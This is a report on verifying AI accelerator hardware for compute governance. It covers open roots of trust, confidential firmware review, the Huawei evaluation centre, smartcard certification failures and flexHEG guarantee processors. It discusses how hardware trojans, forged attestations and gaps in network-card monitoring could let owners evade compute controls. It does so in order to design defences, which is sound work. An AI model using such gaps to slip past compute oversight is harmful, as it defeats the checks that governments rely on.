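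Caliptra's protection against physical attack also depends on the maker. The specification covers attacks that disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use, but not attacks that open its package, which a well-equipped state could attempt. All chips in a product line can use the same key to decrypt their fused secrets, and CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker could recover such a key by destroying one chip. The attacker would still need the encrypted secret from each chip it wanted to imitate, so the specification tells makers to shield the fuses well enough that reading them ruins the chip.

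Finally, Caliptra takes no part in the AI computation. It can sign a statement that an approved operation counter was loaded, but it doesn't monitor the operations. A designer would need another component to do that, such as a guarantee processor. Ansari notes that researchers have recommended OpenTitan or Caliptra as a base for these processors.

### SAFE: private firmware with a public verdict

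An open root of trust still has to attest to firmware that the chip maker keeps secret. Under OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme, approved reviewers can examine that firmware. The programme began in 2023 with NCC Group, Atredis Partners and IOActive as its three approved reviewers.

A manufacturer hires one of the approved firms and shows it the source code in confidence. The firm looks for weaknesses and discusses them with the manufacturer, which can fix them before the review ends. The firm then signs a short public report that names the product and firmware version, gives the review's scope, and lists weaknesses with severity scores. The report also includes a fingerprint of the reviewed firmware, but not the source code.

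A remote verifier can check whether the fingerprint in the report matches the one in a chip's attestation. A regulator could build its own list of approved firmware from SAFE reports, as long as the reviewers had compiled the source code themselves or watched someone do it.

Two NCC consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023. They found a serious flaw in the program that checks new firmware. A malicious surrounding chip could interfere with the circuit that computes fingerprints, so that Caliptra verified a clean copy of the firmware and then ran a malicious one. The developers had fixed this and all the other reported problems by 13 October.

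That result supports outside review, but Kisliakov and colleagues also describe the limits of their review. The firmware contained hundreds of sections that bypass the programming language's memory protections, too many to check in the time available. They examined a few of the circuits, although the RTL was not formally in scope. NCC Group states that its report does not guarantee against future breaches. Thirty person-days is a reasonable effort for finding mistakes, but it gives less assurance that there is no deliberate back door.

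The manufacturer also chooses and pays the reviewer. OCP can refuse to approve a careless firm, but it is an industry body whose members include the manufacturers. A government might prefer the state-accredited laboratories that examine smartcards, or accept SAFE reports only from firms it has approved itself.

Firmware changes often, and each new version has a new fingerprint and needs a new report. According to CHIPS Alliance, engineers from Microsoft and the firm KonaSense have proposed dividing the firmware of server-management chips into packages, each with its own entry in a public log. A reviewer could then focus on the packages that had changed, which would help small manufacturers most.

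SAFE doesn't require an open design. Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP* reports the approval of PUFrt, a root of trust that PUFsecurity licenses commercially. A buyer would need PUFsecurity's permission to repeat a review of PUFrt, whereas anyone can repeat NCC's review of Caliptra.

### Does the silicon match the published design?

Even when a root of trust is open, the block in the physical chip may differ from its RTL. The manufacturer might have altered the block before sending the design to the factory, or the factory might have altered it afterwards.

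The two possibilities need separate checks. Software produces a layout by turning the RTL into a list of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits in the factory's library, and then arranging and connecting them. Two companies that start from the same Caliptra RTL will get different layouts. CHIPS Alliance leaves layout to each chip maker and excludes factory integration from its specification. Someone therefore has to confirm that the layout matches the RTL, and then that the silicon matches the layout.

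The best public evidence on the second check comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). Manufacturing tampered chips would have been expensive, so one group altered the layout files after the chips had been made. This left 40 small differences between the files and the silicon, as if a factory had made unauthorised changes.

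The other group had to find the differences without knowing where they were. They removed material from each chip to expose its lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, and took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each cell in the pictures with the corresponding cell in the layout file.

The group found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those in the three older generations, and missed three subtle ones in the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. The researchers expected better results with a cleaner laboratory, since a speck of dust can hide many cells at 28 nanometres, and with a microscope designed for imaging chips.

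At the same rate, Caliptra's 1.64 million gates would produce at most about 550 false alarms, few enough for people to examine one by one. A chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. But an examiner who checked only the Caliptra block could miss a circuit added elsewhere on the chip to record the decryption key or supply false fingerprints. The examiner would also need to check at least the fuses, the clock and the wiring that connects them to the block.

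Some changes are also hard to see. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues weakened a random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors without altering the shapes or wiring. Other researchers later showed how to reveal such changes with an electron microscope, but their method requires a step beyond comparing shapes.

### Newer manufacturing processes

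The H100 uses a much finer process than any of the four test chips, so the 92.5% figure may not apply to it. All three missed changes were in the newest of the four, which suggests detection gets harder as features shrink, but three are too few to establish a trend.

Later work has shown that much finer circuits can be imaged. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, took three-dimensional X-ray images of part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip, sharp enough to show individual transistors. But the sample was a pillar only a few micrometres wide, and the H100's die would make tens of millions of such pillars. They were also testing the imaging method, not looking for planted changes, so they report no detection rate.

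Infrared photography is cheaper but shows less detail. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware engineer Andrew Huang shone infrared light through the back of chips and photographed them with a modified ordinary camera. This doesn't damage the chips, so an inspector could examine every chip in a suitable package instead of a sample. The pictures are too coarse to show single transistors, but they can reveal the size and position of larger blocks. Huang proposes combining them with electrical tests, since a circuit elaborate enough to fool the tests may be large enough to see.

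### How many chips to examine

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. The formula Shavit's inspectors would use to look for forbidden training runs applies here too, with q now standing for the fraction of altered chips.

Suppose 1% of the chips are altered and the inspector examines 300. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

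This assumes that the microscope never misses an alteration. If it independently misses half of them, the inspector has to replace q with q/2, which roughly doubles the sample:

| Share of chips altered | Sample for a 95% chance, perfect detection | Sample if the microscope misses half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

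Examining more chips helps only if the method misses changes by chance, for example because of dust on one chip. If the method can't detect a particular kind of change at all, it will miss that change on every chip examined.

At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, destroying a sample of 300 would cost $9 million, not including the microscopy. The parties to a treaty covering hundreds of thousands of chips could afford that, but a buyer of a thousand chips could not. The sample for the bottom row of the table would cost about $900 million.

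Fortunately, cheating on compute rules usually takes many altered chips, whereas spying might take only one, in the right server. Hiding a large training run requires thousands of chips with false reports, and these chips would make up a noticeable share of all but the largest fleets.

A factory prints chips from a set of masks, the stencils that carry the layout, so every chip from an altered set has the same alteration. Examining one chip well could be enough to find it. To alter only 1% of the chips, the factory would have to make a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced process, or change finished chips one at a time.

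The inspector has to choose the sample, preferably from chips already installed in the data centre. If the maker supplied the 300 chips, it could supply good ones.

### Who must hold the layout

The comparison requires the layout file, which Puschner and colleagues had but an ordinary buyer would not have. The chip maker and the factory have it, but they are also the two parties that could have altered the chip. For the result to convince anyone else, an independent laboratory would have to receive the file in confidence, photograph the sample and report only whether the photographs matched the file.

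The maker could hand over only the part of the layout that covers the root of trust and its connections, and keep the arithmetic circuits secret. That part would still show TSMC's standard cells, so TSMC would also have to agree. The laboratory could still photograph the rest of the chip, but so could any rival that bought one and had the right microscope.

A dishonest maker could give the laboratory a layout that already included the back door, and the silicon would match it. So the laboratory would also have to compare the layout with the published RTL. Chip companies routinely make such comparisons with commercial software, using intermediate files that only the maker has. The maker would have to explain each legitimate change it had made, such as adding test circuits and its own decryption key.

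Checking a chip against its RTL is harder without the maker's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against a hardware description among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Until they do, the laboratory will need the maker's cooperation even for a block whose RTL is public. But publishing the RTL gives the laboratory a reference that the maker cannot quietly change to match an altered chip. With a closed root of trust, the maker supplies both the chip and the description the laboratory checks it against.

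## Smartcard laboratories and the Huawei centre: showing the design to a trusted reviewer

Caliptra's founders could publish their root of trust because doing so revealed little of commercial value. A company that wants to keep its security circuits or firmware secret can instead show them in confidence to a reviewer, who tells everyone else only the result. Makers of the chips in bank cards and passports have done this for more than two decades. From 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei let a British centre examine its source code on similar terms.

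### How a smartcard chip gets its certificate

The chip in a bank card holds a secret key and uses it to approve payments. Banks want assurance that thieves cannot extract the key, and chip makers do not want to publish their defences. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, meets both needs by dividing the work among several parties.

In December 2025, for example, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified nine variants of a security chip made by the German company Infineon (BSI, 2025). TÜV Informationstechnik, a private evaluation laboratory, examined the design. As in the SAFE programme, the maker normally chooses and pays the laboratory, but here a state agency oversees the laboratory's work and decides whether to accept the result.

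The maker begins by writing a security target, which describes the product, the attacks it should resist and the functions that resist them. It can base this on a protection profile, a published list of requirements for a type of product. The laboratory receives the full security target and extensive design evidence, while the public receives a shortened version. Sec-certs, a website that collects certification documents, lists a public "Security Target lite" of 28 November 2025 for the December certificate. It also lists documents marked confidential, including a report that TÜV wrote for laboratories evaluating products built on the chip.

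How much of the design the laboratory sees depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7.

| Level | What the maker shows the laboratory about the design | Strength of attacker the laboratory must consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | A basic description of the interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | A fuller description of the interfaces, an outline of the main parts | Basic |
| EAL3 | More detail on each part, evidence of security at the maker's sites | Basic |
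| EAL4 | A description of each module, the implementation itself | Enhanced basic |
| EAL5 | The same in a more precise notation, evidence that the design is well structured | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A complete mapping between design and implementation, a mathematical model of the security rules | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification of the interfaces and overall design | High |

At EAL4 and above, "the implementation" means source code, RTL or layout data, all of which AI chip makers guard. At EAL4 and EAL5, the maker gives the laboratory access to all the security-related code but has to map only a sample of it to the design documents. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the maker has added requirements from a higher level. For example, Infineon's December certificate combines EAL5 with the toughest attack testing, which normally comes with EAL6.

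Common Criteria would suit AI chips in two ways. A maker can submit part of a product, so NVIDIA could have its root of trust evaluated without showing anyone its arithmetic circuits. A government could also write a protection profile for a compliance function, such as a counter of arithmetic operations. Every chip maker could design to that profile while keeping its own circuits secret.

Time and money are harder problems. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. *Common Criteria EAL4+*, an advertisement from the laboratory CCLab, offers an evaluation within four months, but at a lower level than most smartcard chips reach. A certificate also applies only to a particular version. This works for smartcard chips because they change slowly, but a maker of AI chips may release new firmware several times a year. Without a quicker procedure for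 small changes, a regulator would often have to choose between certified firmware and firmware with the latest security fixes.

### Whose certificates other countries accept

More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but only to a limited depth. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the arrangement covers EAL1 and EAL2, and extends to EAL4 only for products that follow a protection profile the members developed together. For example, another Infineon chip passed at EAL6, but its certificate is marked for international recognition only up to EAL2 (BSI, 2026).

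Automatic recognition therefore mostly stops below the level at which a laboratory sees the implementation. Even friendly governments prefer not to rely on a foreign laboratory's assessment of a secret design. China and Russia do not belong to the arrangement.

European countries have gone further with one another. An EU regulation of January 2024 created a common certification scheme, which BSI now applies in its Common Criteria work. The higher of the scheme's two levels, "high", covers the three most demanding grades of attack testing, according to *IT Evaluation & Assessment*, a guide from the laboratory atsec. Every member state accepts the certificates. These countries share courts, accreditation rules and a market, so one government has some recourse if another's laboratory does poor work. Parties to an AI treaty might share none of these.

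### Two flaws in certified chips

Laboratories that have seen the design can still miss serious mistakes. In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University, the firm Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University found a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. Attackers could use it to work out secret keys that the chips had generated. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports that the flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012. Some had passed Common Criteria at EAL5+, and some had passed FIPS 140-2, a separate US government standard, so laboratories under both schemes had missed the flaw for about five years.

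The researchers told Infineon on 1 February and waited until 16 October to tell the public, so that manufacturers could prepare updates. By then they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The affected products included electronic identity documents and the security chips that computers use at start-up.

Nemec and colleagues noticed a pattern in keys from Infineon's chips without ever seeing the design. They had collected a large number of keys from various smartcards for an earlier study. The laboratories had privileged access to the implementation, but the outsiders had a different method and a reason to compare many products.

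The flaw disclosed in 2024 went undetected for much longer, more than 14 years according to the GISTRE blog of EPITA, a French engineering school. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, found it in another Infineon library. He notes in *EUCLEAK* that Infineon described one of the chip families he studied as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. NinjaLab counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels that had missed the flaw. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed Caliptra's firmware, later took on a request to reproduce the result.

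Eighty failures are too many to put down to bad luck. If each evaluation had independently had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is

0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%.

The evaluations were probably far from independent. When a card maker builds a product on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating it normally relies on the chip laboratory's confidential report instead of repeating the work. Laboratories also share lists of known attacks and test against them. This saves money, but an attack missing from the list can go untested for years. A regulator could get more for its money from one review by a team with different methods than from another dozen of the usual kind.

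Roche had also found a flaw in chips from Infineon's Dutch competitor NXP, and NinjaLab published it in 2021. Nothing suggests that any of these companies planted a flaw. But someone hiding a back door would try to make it harder to find than an honest mistake, so the smartcard record gives little reassurance to a government that suspects the maker.

A leaked key is about the worst failure possible for compute rules, because an owner could use it to forge reports that a regulator relying on the certificate would have no reason to doubt. Certification is still worth having, since it forces makers to document their defences and have competent attackers test them before a product goes on sale. But a regulator should be able to revoke keys and replace firmware quickly if a certificate turns out to be wrong, and it should let independent researchers buy the chips and publish what they find.

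### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain wanted assurance about a single supplier, Huawei, whose equipment its telephone companies had been installing for years. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff examined the Huawei products used in British networks and reported the problems they found to the government and the operators.

Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but NCSC, the National Cyber Security Centre, directed its work. NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre and reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and senior people from government departments, BT and Vodafone also sat on it. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

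The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how Britain and Huawei protected themselves. All 38 staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they received it, usually for about six months. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. British security teams approved the building, and so did a team from Huawei's headquarters, which had to be satisfied that the building could safely hold all the company's source code. Board members could not pass on confidential information without its owner's written consent.

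The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. Its audits found no major concerns, but in 2020 Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the centre's nine hardware requests. That year a contractual matter, which arose from uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill, also limited NCSC's practical freedom to choose which products to examine, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board objected, saying that NCSC alone should make that choice. Its objection applies to any review of AI chips, because a maker that can influence the selection can keep its weakest product from being examined.

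### What the reviewers found

The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Many were elementary. In one version of a 4G base station's software, reviewers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies but still contained ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating back to 2006.

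The reviewers found that Huawei's programmers often ignored the company's rules for writing secure code. Some had redefined the names of safe functions so that they called unsafe ones, which an inspector searching for the unsafe names would have missed. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to the Chinese state, and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The board could therefore give the government only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment, and even that depended on the centre's work, which had made the defects fairly well understood.

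This result was useful, and no test of a finished product would have shown it so clearly. The board published its findings in detail, with no confidential annex, and Huawei's representatives agreed to the text, so reviewers can evidently be frank in public about a secret design without revealing it.

The reports do not show how Huawei compared with its competitors, because Britain did not put Ericsson or Nokia through the same process. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, Huawei called for an equally robust evaluation of every vendor. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument was reasonable. A government that examined only one maker's AI chips would find faults in them without knowing whether the alternatives were better.

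The reviewers also acquired a list of unrepaired weaknesses in equipment that Huawei sold around the world, which is valuable to an intelligence agency. The centre normally told NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. But the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explains that the centre could delay giving Huawei full details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect its networks first, and that it did so in 2019. The delay had a good defensive reason, but to Beijing it meant that a foreign intelligence agency knew more about a flaw in Chinese equipment than the manufacturer did.

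### Matching the reviewed code to the shipped code

A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The Banbury reviewers read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. Unless the centre could confirm that those binaries were built from the code it had reviewed, Huawei could have shipped a different program from the one it showed.

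For this check, the reviewer compiles the source code and compares the result with the shipped file. This is simple in principle, but Huawei and the centre took most of a decade to make it work for a handful of products.

| Year | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | The centre first tries to match the code and fails, because Huawei's delivery team has been sending only part of it |
| 2016 | Huawei promises to supply the full code and the tools for compiling it |
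| 2017 | Huawei resends all the code, and every new package contains more than the old one |
| 2018 | The centre can rebuild one product, but no British operator can use that version |
| 2019 | The centre has verified eight builds |
| 2020 | Huawei undertakes to make all official releases for British networks verifiable from December |

The omission was innocent, because Huawei's team had been extracting only the code for the features that British operators had bought. But the centre had been judging products from incomplete evidence for several years. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that the full packages had arrived three months before the deadline.

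After that, the difficulty was how Huawei compiled its software. A compiler's output can depend on its version, its settings and other files on the same computer. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work and several copies of the same tools, some of them obsolete. Some tools could produce different binaries from identical source code. The centre could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury, and in early 2019 it and NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

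The centre was looking for a binary equivalent to Huawei's, though not necessarily identical. Attestation would require more care, because an AI chip reports only a fingerprint of its firmware. If the reviewer's file differs from the shipped one by even a date stamp, the fingerprints will not match. The reviewer must either obtain an identical file or explain every difference before approving the shipped file's fingerprint.

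A government could avoid much of this trouble by requiring repeatable builds before a maker sells its first chip. Software engineers know how to produce repeatable builds, and designing them in at the start is far easier than adding them to old code. One careful review of an AI chip's firmware could also serve every customer running the same release. NVIDIA publishes common reference measurements for its firmware, whereas British reviewers had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because four operators used different ones.

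A successful match proves only that the reviewer read the right code, which can still be full of mistakes. By the end of 2020, Huawei had repaired every vulnerability the centre reported that year and had met expectations on matching, yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

### How sanctions undermined the review

The centre never reported finding a back door, but a change in American policy ended Huawei's future in British 5G. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, including its British subsidiary, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations. Because the centre belonged to that subsidiary, it had trouble getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 it moved into a new company, also owned by Huawei, that was not on the list.

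Huawei also began to replace American components, so the centre had to examine unfamiliar hardware. The US government tightened its rules again in May 2020, and NCSC concluded that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products. Britain then decided to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced that 35 operators had received orders to remove it by the end of 2027.

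A review of AI chips could break down in the same way, because it depends on a stable product and on both governments allowing the exchange of tools and information. An agreement between rivals should therefore cover what happens to chips already in use if the reviews stop. Otherwise, one side could end the other's access and then complain that nobody had verified the chips.

### What officials may do with a secret design

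Huawei could keep some control over its code because it owned the building where the code was reviewed, whereas a company that hands its design to a regulator relies on the law for that control.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Congress could still authorise disclosure later, and a chip maker would want to know what would happen in that case.

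The Supreme Court dealt with that question in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, an agricultural chemicals company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' products. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

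The court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
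| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with the exceptions stated in advance | No |

Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure. A chip law should therefore state its terms before anyone submits a design. Congress could say that message formats and test results will be public and that RTL will stay confidential. A maker that then applied for approval would have little ground to complain about the published part. If Congress promised to keep everything secret and later allowed disclosure, the government might owe the maker a very large sum.

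Later cases limit a government's power to require disclosure as a condition of sale. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. In 2015, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court distinguished a licence to sell dangerous chemicals from the ordinary right to sell raisins. An export licence for a controlled AI chip looks more like the licence to sell chemicals. A rule that required disclosure before any chip could be sold inside the United States would be easier to challenge.

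The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids EU officials to disclose business secrets, even after they leave their posts. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only data they strictly need. For high-risk AI systems, an authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient. This procedure does not cover chips, but a chip regulator could copy it by first testing chips at the interface and requesting RTL only if those tests left a specific question open.

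Legal duties deter careless and dishonest officials. They offer less protection against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the regulator's computers, and no court can make a leaked design secret again. Reviewers should therefore examine each design where it is kept, as the Banbury staff did, instead of gathering copies of every chip maker's designs in one government archive.

### Opening AI chips to outside experts

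Some supporters of compute governance would apply this model to AI chips by law. They argue that effective rules will need new legislation anyway, and that this legislation could require chip makers to let outside experts audit their designs under a duty of secrecy. The experts would focus on the security features that produce attestations. On this view, keeping the design simple enough to check matters more than publishing it. Apple's Mac software, much of which is secret, is arguably more secure than many systems whose code anyone can read.

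This is a good proposal for a government regulating companies under its own laws. It would deal with the main weakness of NVIDIA's attestation system, that outsiders must take NVIDIA's word for what the approved firmware does. The centre in Banbury found hundreds of problems in a year with fewer than 40 people, and an AI chip's security firmware gives reviewers much less to examine than a national telephone network. The government should choose the reviewers and the products, even if the makers pay for the reviews. It should also require repeatable builds, and combine the review with chip imaging if it suspects that the silicon differs from the design.

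The usual objection is that an audit only replaces trust in the maker with trust in the auditor, and rival states have no auditor they both trust. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for checks built into AI chips. The limits on Common Criteria recognition support their view, since even allies seldom automatically accept one another's evaluations of secret designs.

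Rivals might not need a shared reviewer if each sent its own. A treaty could accept a firmware version only after American and Chinese teams had both read the source, compiled it and signed the fingerprint. Neither government would have to trust the other's experts. Huawei's decade in Banbury shows that a company may open its code to a foreign government in exchange for market access. The reviewers there were British citizens vetted by Britain. NVIDIA would risk relatively little by showing Chinese reviewers a root of trust that does no AI arithmetic, though it might need an American export licence.

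It is harder to ensure that reviewers report the flaws they find. NCSC wanted Huawei's flaws repaired because British networks depended on the equipment. Under a treaty, each state would also be a prover, accounting for its own chips. If a state's review team found a way to forge attestations, it could report the flaw so that both sides got the repair. It could also keep the flaw secret and sign the firmware, so that its government could use the flaw to cheat later. Adding more national teams would make someone more likely to find the flaw, but would also give more governments the chance to exploit it.

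Confidential review therefore suits domestic rules and agreements among close allies. It could also give rivals some extra evidence, but it is too weak to be their only check on each other. Baker and colleagues treat the chip's own security features as one of six largely independent layers of checks. Another layer would use separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. These devices could be simple enough for every party to inspect completely, and some versions could work with AI chips already in use.

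## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: a separate device that checks the chip

Another way to check a closed AI chip is to put a simpler, open device beside it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a detailed plan for doing this. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the data going into and out of the AI chip. A sealed enclosure around both would destroy the device's secret keys if anyone opened it. The chip maker could keep its RTL and firmware secret because the verifier would rely mainly on the guarantee processor.

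David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came up with the idea. A first design appeared in August 2024 in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). ARIA then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

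### What the enclosure contains

The enclosure holds one or more AI chips, their memory and the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can encrypt outgoing data so that only chosen recipients can read it, and sign statements about the work the chips have done. A company could use these statements to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number, the data or the model.

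The guarantee processor's design and software would be public. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from an open security block such as OpenTitan and comparing random samples of the finished chips with the published design. Governments that distrust one another's factories could also use three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer. They would run the same program and act on a majority vote, so a back door in one would not be enough to falsify a result.

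In Dalrymple's more ambitious original concept, devices would automatically enforce rules that many countries had agreed, and no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A processor cannot detect malicious intent, and governments would want to inspect some of the enclosures, which requires a register of owners and locations. The 2025 version therefore makes enforcement optional. A device can instead produce signed evidence, which the owner may hand over voluntarily or because a government requires it.

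### Reading the chip's reports or controlling its data

The simplest guarantee processor would plug into a spare slot in the server. It could read the AI chip's operation counters, parts of its memory, or the instructions the server sends to the chip. NVIDIA already lets other companies' devices read its chips' memory directly, so a third party could build an early version without seeing any RTL.

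But these readings come from the chip itself or pass through other parts first. A chip with a hidden mode could supply false counts, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the memory readings. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked this kind of access, so NVIDIA might have to change the mode.

A stronger proposed design, called the interlock, would put the guarantee processor on the data path. In the full version, data and instructions could reach the AI chip only through the interlock, which could block them. The verifier could then treat the chip as a black box, because even if the chip's counters were wrong, it could not exchange data with other chips without going through the interlock. This is especially useful for checking training, because each chip on its own seems to be doing ordinary multiplication, and only the traffic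 between chips shows that thousands of them are working on one model.

An interlock closer to the chip can monitor more of the chip's activity but has to work faster. The table uses Petrie and Aarne's figures for the H100. The last column follows from who controls each connection.

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Encryption work, as a share of the chip's computing power | What the chip maker would have to disclose |
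| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% | The memory connections and their timing, probably as part of a joint redesign |
| On NVLink, between chips | 900 GB | About 3% | NVLink's connectors, protocol and timing |
| Between the server and the wider network | 128 GB | About 0.5% | Little, since the slot and network standards are public |

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-centre owners would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1% or 2%, and about 5% if a regulation required it. Encrypting NVLink traffic would exceed the 1–2% limit, but NVIDIA's Blackwell systems already do this for customers who want confidentiality, so the additional cost might be small. A cheaper method authenticates only a random sample of messages, without the owner knowing which ones. The traffic would no longer be confidential, and a few altered messages might get through.

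To check the chip's calculations as well as its traffic, the guarantee processor must also know how the chip stores numbers, where each result is in memory, and exactly when the result is complete. Reading a result too early would make a compliant chip fail the check. None of this information requires the complete RTL. A third party could learn much of it by measuring ordinary jobs, but the work would go much faster with the chip maker's help.

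### Building the interlock into a network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the server's network card the most promising place for a third party to start. Modern cards can already encrypt traffic and run small programs, and they handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. Data-centre owners can also replace them. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Its Nitro cards already help keep customers' work separate.

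A company that makes neither AI chips nor data centres could therefore supply the checking device, and with some adaptation the same device might work with several makers' chips. If a regulator published the device's commands and message formats as a compliance interface, several suppliers could compete to make it, and NVIDIA would not have to license its chip design to any of them.

The main weakness of this position is that the network card can monitor only traffic that leaves the server through it. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards, so an owner could run a job inside one rack while the cards monitor little of it. The enclosure or other guarantee processors would also have to cover the rack's separate management and storage connections.

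For rules about very large training runs, this blind spot may be acceptable. If each chip completes 10^15 useful operations a second, one rack would need more than four years to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To finish sooner, a developer would have to connect many racks, and the traffic between them would pass through the cards. A rule about running finished models would be much harder to check this way, since one rack can run a large model by itself.

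The cards can also show which chips are working together, which NVIDIA's attestation reports cannot. Before a job starts, the owner declares which devices may exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a session key and sends it encrypted to the approved recipients, so no other device can read the traffic. In one version, the devices first need approval from an outside authority, which would have a record of every cluster. In the other, each device looks up the recipients' public keys in a local table without reporting to anyone.

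Building such a card is easier than getting it into data centres. The largest cloud companies have their own network hardware, encryption and procedures, and replacing them would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to need substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators, even if neither helped develop the card.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix gives mn results. Each result takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the total is

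operations ≈ 2mkn.

If m, k and n are all 8,192, one matrix multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations. A guarantee processor can add up these operation counts from the sizes of the matrices alone, regardless of what the numbers in them represent.

The owner might declare the wrong sizes, so the guarantee processor also has to check a few randomly chosen results by recomputing them. Recomputing one result in this example takes about 16,000 operations, a negligible fraction of the total. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be about as powerful as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing blocks, or roughly 0.5% of the chip, though they think less could be enough.

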